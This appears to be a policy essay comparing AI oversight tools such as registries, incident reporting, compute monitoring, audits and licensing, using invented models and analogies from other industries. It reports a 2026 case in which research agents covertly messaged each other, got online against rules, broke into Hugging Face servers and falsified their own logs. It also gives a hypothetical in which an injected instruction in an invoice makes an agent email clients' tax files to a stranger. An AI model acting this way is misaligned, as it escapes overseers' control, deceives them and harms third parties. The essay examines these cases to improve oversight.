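| 14 May | Halvard Labs | petrel-2-0428 | Sometimes confuses units since an update on 28 April |

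If officials sort the reports by name, they see five systems with one complaint each and probably open no inquiry. If they search for "Petrel", they find the last three reports but miss the hospital and the pharmacy, which are the most worrying cases. The three include the nursing home, which was using the older Petrel 1 and had fed it a blurred scan. Because that error happened in February, officials might conclude that the April update wasn't to blame.

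If there had been a common identifier, the hospital, the pharmacy and the vet would all have reported petrel-2-0428. Officials would have seen four reports about one version, all following the same update, and could have asked Halvard to reverse the update that afternoon.

Guha and colleagues argue that incident reporting only works if regulators can recognise when different reports concern the same model, and that registration helps by giving each model a name. Without that name, they write, regulators may struggle to work out which developer to contact and whether the system in a report is still in use. They also warn that if several agencies keep separate registries and incident databases, officials may miss patterns that span them.

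The name has to be precise, though, because an identifier for a whole family of models would have grouped the nursing home's report with the others. The 2024 registry design also records each version's name, so it would work here if people quoted the version. The hospital would also need to know which model CareDesk runs on. Chinese apps have to display their model's name and filing number, which would give the hospital this information. Elsewhere, an official would have to ask CareDesk's maker.

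Officials can't work out how common a fault is from incident reports alone, even well-matched ones. Suppose Petrel 2 answered 20 million medical questions in May and was the subject of four incident reports, while a rival answered 50,000 and was the subject of two. Petrel 2 has twice as many reports, but the rival's rate is 200 times higher, at one report per 25,000 answers against one per 5 million. Officials would also need usage figures, which incident reports and registry entries don't normally contain.

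When there are only a few reports, a person can match them by hand. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an editor at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, grouped twelve articles and company statements under one heading, *Incident 1604*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. It created two entries for the same break-in, so anyone counting entries would have counted it twice. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) was created on 20 July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agent it was, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) was created the next day.

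The model most responsible has also had several names. OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" in July and "Internal Model 1" in August. METR calls what appears to be the same model "HPIM", for highly persistent internal model, and the AI Incident Database lists an "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model". A registry that only covers models from their release would not have shown whether these names refer to the same model, because OpenAI never planned to release the model.

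### Who could have known about the break-in, and when?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the timing. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. Many of the agents running on them were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviors in late May.

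On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The managers handling that incident didn't realise agents had been talking to one another. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

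Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had told law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's own alarms led it to discover that its models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

| Source of information | What it could have shown | Earliest date |
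|---|---|---|
| Registry entry due at release | Nothing about the main model | Never |
| Registry entry due at first internal use | That the model existed, and who was responsible for it | May or June |
| Pre-release test | That GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was good at hacking | Before its limited release on 26 June |
| Audit of internal work | That agents were getting online against the rules | Late May |
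| Incident report covering near misses | The same warning signs | Late May |
| Incident report due only after harm | The attack itself | 11 July |

A pre-release test might even have been reassuring. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. Someone testing that version could have learned that the model was capable of such an attack but seen little sign that it would attempt one. The break-in also happened during a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than its products have.

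An auditor inside the company in June could have asked why agents that hadn't been given internet access were reaching the internet. They might also have found that OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That alert would have come sooner than any government could act, so checking that the monitor is switched on may be one of the most useful things an auditor does.

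The investigation that did take place suggests what outsiders can learn when they have access to a company's records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but it couldn't have learned their motives from those logs.

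The agents had also worked out how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records METR assessed were false in places, though only on a small scale. METR had so much material to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Anyone investigating a large incident in the future will face both problems.

An ordinary audit would have started with how OpenAI had handled the warnings, but METR did not examine this, because the agreed scope excluded it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the report was good but did not discuss OpenAI's organisational failures.

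### Reporting before anyone gets hurt

A duty to report near misses could have given officials about six weeks' notice, from late May to 11 July, depending on the reporting deadline. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as reportable and taken the full 15 days that California allows, the report would have arrived on 12 July, a day too late.

Officials would also have had to react differently from OpenAI's own staff, who had the same information and let the test continue. An overworked state office might have filed the report away and done nothing. The better argument for reporting near misses is that someone outside the company would have had the right to ask questions, and that managers might have looked harder at the message board if they had been required to describe it to a regulator.

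OpenAI may not have had to report even the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Since nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, the attack could fit only the category for models that deceive their developers. They think it is arguable whether the attack met each of that category's conditions, and that the hardest to meet is a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

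California had concluded by 10 August that the attack did not qualify, according to Mission Local. METR published its findings on 26 August. They make the deception requirement easier to meet, because agents that falsify their own records are plainly trying to mislead whoever reads them. Lawyers could still argue about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to settle such questions before it files a report, although the report is meant to help answer them.

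European law may have a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has sent the Commission a report about a separate episode in the spring, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. The filing doesn't settle the legal question, because companies can report incidents voluntarily. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it came soon enough to be useful.

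Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report incidents based on what could be learned from them, including surprising behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer could send a short notice while dealing with the problem and later a full account of how well it had isolated the model, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and how quickly it told the victims. OpenAI now wants a tougher law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

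One risk is too many trivial reports. Models often cheat on tests, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies before this one. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic logs and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigation. Lawmakers could combine this with a single trigger for immediate notice, such as a model reaching any outside system that its developer had told it not to use. That trigger, which would have applied in late May, wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the model was being deceptive or how close the world had come to catastrophe.

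Companies will report more freely if they don't expect every report to become public. California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but lets officials pass them to the governor, legislators, other agencies and the federal government. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in again affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

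But secrecy makes it harder to match an attack with a developer's records. Hugging Face's public post let OpenAI, or any other developer, compare the attack with its own records. If Hugging Face had told only a state office, the office would have had to ask each developer in turn. A registry would not have helped much, because a victim usually cannot tell which model attacked it.

### Finding a model that nobody registered

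Incident reports can expose an unregistered model only after it causes trouble. Compute monitoring might find one earlier, because a large training run needs a lot of equipment.

Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The company needs

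10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With servers and cooling, these would draw about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce the numbers, but the company would still have to buy or rent thousands of them.

If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It can multiply the number of chips by the time to estimate the largest model the customer could have trained. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required operators of large clusters to collect a customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer meant to train a model covered by the bill. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large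 training runs.

A compute provider can look for signs of training without reading the customer's files. Network traffic shows when thousands of chips work in step for weeks, which usually means training. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of the work is a model producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

A customer can also split the work among several providers. If our secretive company rented 4,000 chips from each of eight providers, no provider would see more than about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Officials could add up the providers' reports, but only if all eight had recorded the customer in the same way. A company that rented through eight subsidiaries would cause the same confusion as a hospital that reports a fault in "CareDesk". Customer checks also don't apply to developers that own their data centres, as several of the largest do.

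Chip sales records would cover those owners. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government could require each of them to report its large buyers, then compare those buyers with the registry. A firm with 50,000 chips and no registered model would be worth contacting. Most such firms would have an innocent explanation, since companies also use these chips for advertising, weather forecasting and running other people's models. The records also become less accurate over time, because owners resell chips, rent them out or smuggle them abroad.

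Data centres are the hardest part to hide, because building one takes planning permission, a large electricity connection and months of construction that anyone can follow in satellite photographs. Officials therefore get early warning of a new competitor with its own site, but they learn very little about what happens inside, or about a company that rents a few rows of servers in a building it shares with fifty others.

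### Training too small to notice

Compute monitoring works best for models that need the most computing, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations. Training a model with 10^25 operations would take about 3,200 of the same chips for 90 days and draw less than 5 megawatts. Plenty of ordinary businesses rent that much computing. Officials could lower the reporting threshold for providers, but would then get many more reports about customers who don't interest them.

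Developers can also train one model across several sites. This is slower because the sites have to exchange updates over long distances, but methods that exchange them less often have made it more practical. Eight sites with 400 chips each would hardly attract attention. A well-known company probably would not go to this trouble to avoid filing a form, but a developer evading a licence or an export rule might.

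Modified open-weight models are effectively invisible to officials. Removing the safeguards from the invented Tern model took about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, which 64 rented chips could do in about two hours at the same speed as before. If a modified copy does harm, officials will most likely hear about it from a victim.

Compute records would not have given any warning of the break-in at Hugging Face either. OpenAI's enormous computing power was already well known, and its agents were running in tests that the company had started itself. Chip counts can help find an unknown developer, but they provide almost no information about how a known developer's models behave.

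### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a problem before there is an incident to report. The AI Incident Database's entry on the break-in includes a *New York Times* article about two OpenAI employees who had warned top executives months earlier that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The executives ignored them. If the employees had gone to a regulator, it might have learned of the weakness before the first agent got online.

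Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers, is adding 38 people to its AI Office, and can interview companies' staff during investigations. California keeps reports out of public records if they come from employees its law protects.

A whistleblower can tell officials about things that registration forms don't cover, such as an unregistered model or a safety team that managers overruled. But officials can't schedule these reports or rely on them. An employee may know only some of the facts or have a grudge, so officials would usually need an audit or a formal demand for documents to find out whether the employee was right. A promise of confidentiality also gives the employee little protection when only six people knew about the problem.

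## How could the tools work together?

Each oversight tool has gaps that another could fill, provided the information gets from one to the other.

| Tool | What it shows | What it misses | When it applies | Who supplies the information | What it needs from other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Policies, test summaries and other published facts | Secrets, and whatever the developer leaves out | At release and at set intervals | The developer | Audits, to check the claims |
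| Registration | Which models exist and who answers for them | Unregistered models, false entries, behaviour in use | At release or first internal use, then at each update | The developer | Compute records, to find missing models; audits, to check entries |
| Compute monitoring | Large clusters and long training runs | Small runs, modified open-weight models, how any model behaves | Before and during training | Chip makers, cloud providers, data centres | A registry, to show which large users have already filed |
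| Evaluation | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | Dangers nobody tested for | Before release and after large changes | Testers, with access from the developer | A registry, to choose models; incident reports, to suggest new tests |
| Audit | Internal records, decisions and unreleased models | Developers that refuse, and well-hidden faults | Yearly or continuously | The developer's files and staff | A list of developers, and claims to check |
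| Incident reporting | Harm, and near misses if the law covers them | Faults that nobody notices or can trace | After something goes wrong | Developers, customers, victims, employees | A common name for each model; audits, to find the cause |
| Licensing | Whatever the application and review contain | Unlicensed models and later changes | Before training or release | The developer and the regulator's testers | Evaluations, as evidence; compute records, to catch evasion |

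Officials depend on the developer for information or access with five of the seven tools. Only compute monitoring and incident reporting draw much on other sources. A government could adopt the other five and still have only each developer's own account of its models.

Some tools also make others more effective. Brundage and colleagues point out that checking a company's claims achieves little if the company claims only to have thought about safety. Disclosure rules can require it to make claims that an auditor can test. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers before any licensing scheme begins. A licensing office would need whistleblowers because it would have few other ways to learn that a company is using an unapproved model internally.

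### Medical devices

American rules for medical devices combine registration, licensing, inspection and incident reporting. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, manufacturers must register their premises, confirm the details every year and list their devices. The other requirements depend on risk. Most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages, can go on sale without a review. For most devices in the middle class, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For most in the highest class, such as pacemakers, the manufacturer must submit clinical data and get approval. The FDA also inspects factories and must approve any study of a high-risk experimental device in advance, so the system covers some use before sale.

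Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* explains that a 1990 law also requires hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths involving a device directly to the FDA, as well as to the manufacturer. A manufacturer reluctant to report a faulty pump therefore knows that the hospital probably will. The FDA also keeps a database of device identifiers, with each product's model and version, which McKernon and colleagues describe as a way to track devices throughout their lives. Officials can use it to match the hospital's report with the manufacturer's.

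The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) notes that Congress meant review before sale and control afterwards to work together. A regulator can allow a low-risk device onto the market with little review if it will learn about problems later. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could register many models and review only a few, but this reasoning fails for irreversible harm.

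Two parts of the FDA's system for medical devices would transfer badly to advanced AI. A developer could call each new model substantially equivalent to the last, even though a modest change in training can produce a new ability. Incident reports may also work less well for software. The FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI by August 2024, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* calls it unclear how well the existing reporting system captures their problems. Nurses notice when a pump stops, but if a program reads scans slightly worse for some patients, the results look like ordinary mistaken diagnoses.

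### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that work with pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin, inspects a new applicant's site before the work can begin. The programme calls this registration, but it is a licence, because officials issue a certificate only once the laboratory meets every requirement.

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with permission to handle the substances. During the year it carried out 196 inspections and barred 18 people after FBI records checks. Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases, which include accidental exposures of staff. None of the releases made anyone ill, but the regulator probably learned more about weak procedures from these reports than it would have by waiting for a death.

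The programme also shows how a registry can guide inspections. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that officials had not formally assessed which activities were most dangerous, so they could not be sure that they were inspecting the right ones. By 2020 they were setting priorities with two scores, one based on the laboratory's size and the substances it held, taken from its registration form, and the other on its past violations. An AI regulator could similarly rank developers for audit, using their past incidents and the test results in the registry.

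Checking everything in advance is slow. In 2024, the programme approved one application that it had received in 2019. Officials also approved 960 changes to existing registrations that year, about four for each organisation. An AI developer might make four changes to a model in a month.

The combination has not prevented every lapse. Scientific American reports that in 2014 a government laboratory failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to less secure laboratories, potentially exposing more than 80 scientists. An army laboratory mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories, and the FDA disclosed that someone had found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage closet. Registration would have missed the vials because nobody remembered having them.

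The programme's two parent agencies also run their own laboratories, which creates a conflict of interest. Since December 2017, each agency has led the inspections of the other's laboratories. A government that builds frontier models would need a similar arrangement.

The programme also has no authority over laboratories that hold none of its listed substances. In December 2022, a building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. Federal health officials reported no evidence of listed substances there, though the committee complains that they relied on labels and refused to test the vials.

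The operators had bought pathogens from respected American suppliers. The committee notes that customers must show identification to buy certain cold medicines, but that no such rule covers most pathogens. Similar customer checks by cloud providers would give officials a way to find an unregistered AI developer without relying on chance.

### When the company does the checking

Combining tools adds little if the same company does the work behind each of them. By 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own engineers, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Their work included the flight controls. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes happened outside the United States, so they do not appear in the American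 safety record that supporters of licensing cite.

The Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Transportation, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That process still left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, the flight-control software behind the crashes. In its preliminary report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also found that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA.

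Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of them felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The aircraft formally had a government check in addition to the manufacturer's, but much of the government check came from people whose careers depended on the manufacturer. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protections.

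The FDA uses outsiders more cautiously. It has accredited 12 organisations to carry out the first review of 670 types of device. The reviewer cannot be the device's maker, and the FDA makes the final decision within 30 days of the reviewer's recommendation. Making the final decision keeps some expertise inside the agency, although a tired official could still accept recommendations without checking them.

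Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made a similar mistake with credit ratings. Rules for banks and investment funds relied on ratings from a few private agencies, so institutions could hold less capital or make fewer checks if their investments were rated highly. But the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, and could go to a competitor if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top marks to many securities built from risky home loans. Their models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide and cause loans in different cities to fail together. When this happened, investors' risk was not spread as they had thought.

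An AI law that accepted any private audit as proof of safety could repeat this, and so could an auditor that also sells advice. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, and the firm ended up checking work it had helped design. At OpenAI, Goodfire works mainly for the company's own researchers, so treating its findings as an audit would raise the same concern.

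### One model from training to incident

No country runs all seven tools together. Suppose one does, and that the invented company Halvard Labs is building Petrel 3 there.

In January Halvard applies for permission to train the model with 4 × 10^26 operations. Officials check its security and agree. In April its cloud provider reports that Halvard has had a cluster capable of 2 × 10^20 operations a second for 90 days. At 40% of capacity, the cluster could have performed

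0.4 × (2 × 10^20) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations.

An official asks about the difference and learns that the rest went to failed runs and small experiments. If Halvard had never applied, the provider's report would have been the first sign that the model existed.

Later in April, Halvard's engineers start using Petrel 3 to write code, and the company files a short notice with the registry. The registry issues an identifier, petrel-3-0420, which is used in every later document. Halvard mentions in the notice that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so government testers ask for that version and test its hacking ability first. They find that it can break into a simulated company network, but that Halvard's filters block nearly all requests for this kind of attack.

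The testers send their results to the registry and to the licensing office. The office permits release on the condition that only vetted security companies get a version without the filters. Halvard files its full entry and publishes a summary of the tests. Customers who look up the model in June can see the condition, but not the details that would help someone defeat the filters.

Auditors arrive in September with the entry, the test results and the licence. Halvard can't change its account to suit their questions, because it has already committed to one. The auditors compare the version customers are using with the one the government tested, and discover that Halvard began letting the model send email in August. They record this under the model's identifier and recommend a new test, which Halvard schedules for November.

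In October an accounting firm's software agent, which runs on Petrel 3, reads an invoice with an instruction hidden in the text. The agent follows the instruction and emails several clients' tax files to a stranger. The firm reports the incident and includes the model's identifier. An official looks up the model's registry entry, finds the auditors' note about email, and calls Halvard's emergency number. Halvard disconnects the email tool that evening.

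If businesses have to check the registry before using a model, officials can also use its log of those checks to find other firms to warn. The licensing office adds a condition about email. The testers add hidden instructions to their standard tests, so the next developer's model will face them before release.

The information could have been lost at several points. If the auditors had reported only to Halvard's board, the official would have spent days finding out what had changed since the test. Transluce, one of the assessors at OpenAI, works on terms closer to that arrangement. The accounting firm might also have had no duty to report, or might have known its software only by the seller's name.

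The auditors found the problem a month before it did any harm, but nobody stopped it. Somebody needed the power to make Halvard disconnect the tool in September, or at least to bring the test forward, and a shared database would not have provided that power, even with perfect records.

Insurers could use the same records. Brundage and colleagues argue that verified audits would help insurers distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and that the premiums would give officials an outside estimate of risk. This should work for leaks of tax files, which are common enough for insurers to price. Premiums would be a poorer guide to the risk of catastrophes, because insurers would have no past losses to work from.

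### How many faults would the tools catch?

A simple calculation shows how much the tools depend on one another. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that developers register 90% of risky models, that auditors examine half of the registered ones, and that an audit finds a serious fault 60% of the time. Audits then catch

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%

of the faults. Now add a separate channel for reports from employees, customers and victims, which catches 30% of faults whether or not a model is on the registry. If the two work independently, a fault escapes only when both miss it, so together they catch

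1 − (0.73 × 0.70) ≈ 49%.

| | 90% registered | 40% registered |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 27% | 12% |
| Reports alone | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 49% | 38% |

When registration falls to 40%, audits lose more than half their value, but the combined figure falls by only about 10 percentage points. The separate channel partly protects the system against a bad registry, such as one whose threshold misses most frontier models.

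Whether a government should spend more on registration or on audits depends on where the gap is. With 90% registration, finding every remaining model would raise the combined total from 49% to 51%, while auditing every registered model would raise it to 68%. A government with a nearly complete registry and too few auditors should therefore hire auditors. With only 40% registration, auditing every registered model would bring the total to just 47%, because most risky models would be unregistered and so would not be audited.

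The calculation assumes that auditors choose models at random. If they used registry entries to choose, and the half they examined contained 80% of the faults in registered models, audits would catch 43% and the combined total would be about 60%. The pathogen programme's scoring of laboratories is meant to produce the same kind of gain. The gain would be smaller if developers learned which answers attracted auditors and wrote their entries to avoid attention.

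### Shared blind spots

The 49% figure also depends on the assumption that an audit's chance of finding a fault is independent of whether anyone else reports it. In practice, faults that are easy for auditors to find tend to be easy for others to find too.

Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are subtle. Audits catch 50% of the obvious ones and 4% of the subtle ones, while reports catch 55% and 5%. The averages are still 27% and 30%, but together the two tools catch about 78% of the obvious faults and 9% of the subtle ones, or 43% overall. Four out of five of the faults they miss are subtle. If those include the most dangerous ones, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, the 43% total makes oversight look more effective than it is. In the extreme case, where audits find only faults that someone would have reported anyway, audits add nothing to the 30% that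 reports catch.

The effect grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses methods of making AI systems safe rather than ways of overseeing companies, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

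Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be more valuable than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. In the example above, the independent reporting channel adds about 22 percentage points to the 27% of faults that audits catch. A hotline that caught only 25% of faults, all of which auditors miss, would add 25 points.

China's 2008 milk scandal shows how several checks can all miss the same problem if they use the same method. A producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Standard tests estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so watered-down milk with melamine in it would pass no matter how many laboratories ran the test.

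AI oversight could easily develop the same weakness. Government testers, auditors and developers might all use the same tests for biological risk, and many of the people running those tests once worked at the same few companies. All three groups may also read logs that the developer's software produced, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked out how to falsify their records. An unregistered model also tends to go unreported, since a victim may not know what it was.

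A company that wants to hide something makes this worse, because it can look for gaps in every tool. It might train below the threshold, keep the model internal and tell its staff little. The company would choose these steps together, so multiplying the tools' separate chances of failure would badly understate the risk that they all fail.

Officials can make shared errors less likely by getting information from people with different interests. A cloud provider's bill, a customer's complaint and an employee's warning are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Independent researchers help too, although Guha and colleagues warn that registration may undermine their work. A ban on using unregistered models could stop a university from studying one.

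### One incident, several filings

Using several tools can mean reporting the same facts several times. From January 2027, an American developer could have to report a serious incident separately, and by different deadlines, to California, New York and Illinois, and also to the European Commission if the model is on sale in the EU.

Makers of medical devices have faced differing reporting deadlines for years. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities, finds that manufacturers must report a death involving a device to China's regulator within 24 hours. The limit is 10 days in the European Union and Canada, generally 15 in Japan, and 30 in the United States. A company selling the same device in all five places has to track every deadline while it is still investigating the death.

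The pathogen programme is one model for avoiding duplicate filings within a country. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly and use a single form, and each laboratory has a lead agency that handles its paperwork and coordinates with the other. In 2024 both agencies oversaw 50 of the 230 organisations and carried out 53 inspections together. An AI developer could likewise file once with a lead office, which would send copies to every agency with a legal right to them.

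It makes more sense for the agencies to share a form than to merge. A shared form saves companies from answering the same questions twice, and it still lets people with different expertise read each entry. A security specialist and a biologist, for example, may notice different problems. Merging the agencies would save more paperwork, but it would leave one group of officials with one set of habits.

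### Sharing between countries

Common standards make it easier for one country to use another's work. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality-control rules for medical device makers have incorporated an international standard, so a manufacturer can reuse much of its paperwork in other countries that follow the standard. AI has no such standard for the basic facts in a registry. Regulators would first have to agree on how to count training compute and when a modified model needs a new name.

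McKernon and colleagues want each country to run its own registry in a compatible format. They expect this to help governments share information quickly after an unforeseen emergency. The least sensitive information would often be enough. If a model started attacking hospitals in several countries, officials would need its identifier, the developer's emergency number and a description of the attack, but not its architecture or any test results that could help someone repeat the attack.

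Governments will be much slower to exchange anything with military value. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back even from Britain's testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could confirm to rival governments that each side's companies were keeping to an agreement, without revealing the companies' secrets. It would be hard to find an auditor that both Washington and Beijing trusted, and each would worry about what the auditor might tell the other.

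Countries could more easily start by sharing incident reports, because a fault in a widely sold model threatens customers wherever it is sold. A hospital in Leeds and one in Ohio, for example, may be running the same version of Petrel 3. If both hospitals use the same identifier for it in their reports, officials in either country can warn the other without revealing how the model works.

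## In what order should the tools be introduced?

No government could introduce all seven tools at once. Each needs its own law, staff and methods, and a government's first choices tend to shape the later ones. Researchers have proposed several orders. They disagree mainly about whether it is worse to act in ignorance or to act too late.

### Where to start

McKernon and colleagues would start with a light registry and keep it separate from standards and licences. They accept that licences work well in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know which precautions reduce them. In 2024 they thought AI was far from that point, with immature safety tests, company security and even incident reporting. Combining licences with an early registry would slow releases, anger developers and enforce standards whose effects nobody understood. A registry alone would give officials information,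 and practice in interpreting it, before they had to write stricter rules.

Guha and colleagues also argue from the government's lack of information, but they would introduce incident reports first. Their longer article points out that American agencies already run such systems for drugs, cyberattacks, consumer products, aviation and workplaces, so an AI system could copy much from them. Next they would add independent audits, with a public body supervising the auditors, and they would use light registration to support the incident reports. They say registration is most clearly useful when it informs a decision the government has to make. A registry built before anyone knows what those decisions are could collect facts that no official uses.

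The two groups disagree about whether incident reporting is ready, and each is partly right. Governments know how to receive and sort reports, but they have not settled what counts as an AI incident, which is why California's law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how detailed the rules should be at each stage than on which tool comes first. It proposes that lawmakers begin with a broad principle, such as requiring developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Each developer would decide how to meet it, and might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Regulators would watch closely, perhaps with staff based permanently in the developers' offices, and could order changes. As good practice became clearer and regulators gained expertise,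 they would turn more of the principle into specific rules.

This approach assumes that officials find it easier to judge a company's precautions than to design them, that developers are best placed to invent better ones, and that developers are rich enough to cope with vague rules. Schuett and colleagues say that a more detailed rulebook might be better if such assumptions are wrong. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later moved towards broader principles. Reporting duties are an exception, because a government can already list the facts it wants about a model. A registry could therefore have fixed questions from the start while safety standards stayed general.

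Supporters of early licensing think the danger may arrive before any of this is finished. In 2023 they included Altman and several senators. Guha and colleagues mention Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, who proposed a commission with licensing powers over the largest technology companies, and Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who wanted licences for advanced models. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime that would stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

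Matheny's concern about sharing is the strongest reason to hurry. Anderljung and colleagues report that Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that people posted the weights on several websites within a week. If the model had been dangerous, officials could not have gotten it back, even with a complete registry entry.

Guha and colleagues object that a licensing system would take months or years to set up. That is a good reason not to expect quick results, but it is also a reason to start early. If a licensing office takes two years to build, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting will have no office for the two years after that evidence appears.

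Anderljung and colleagues take a middle position. They want governments to encourage standards and collect information straight away, but to require licences only if evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

### Which tools can start without a registry?

Licensing, audits and incident reports can all work without a registry because there are only ten or so large developers, so the registry does not have to come first.

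| Tool | With ten developers | With several hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An official can check ten websites | A missing report is easy to overlook |
| Incident reporting | Officials can phone the developer and ask which version failed | Officials struggle to match reports that use different names |
| Audit | Everyone knows which companies to audit | Officials need a list to see who has avoided an audit |
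| Evaluation | Testers can ask each developer for its newest models | Testers need some basis for choosing |
| Compute monitoring | Officials recognise most of the big users | Officials need a list of developers to compare with the big users |
| Licensing | Each application creates a record | The same, although unlicensed developers are harder to find |

Licensing is the most demanding tool, but it depends least on an existing registry. A license application contains nearly everything a registry entry would, so the licensing office builds its own registry as it processes applications.

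The phone calls in the table work only if developers answer officials' questions truthfully. At this stage, officials need the legal power to question developers and an emergency number for each company more than they need a registry. A registry would save them time, and they would learn from its regular updates about models they hadn't thought to ask about.

The database becomes more important as the number of developers grows. Suppose an office receives *n* incident reports a year without common names for the models. To find the ones that concern the same model, staff might have to compare every pair, which means

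*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons.

Comparing every pair among 20 reports takes 190 comparisons, which one person could finish in an afternoon at a minute each. With 2,000 reports, there are about two million pairs, and the same person would need more than 16 years of full-time work. If each report came with an identifier, sorting all 2,000 would take less than a week. Software could do much of the comparing, but it couldn't discover that a hospital's CareDesk runs on the invented model Petrel 2 if neither of the reports being compared includes that fact.

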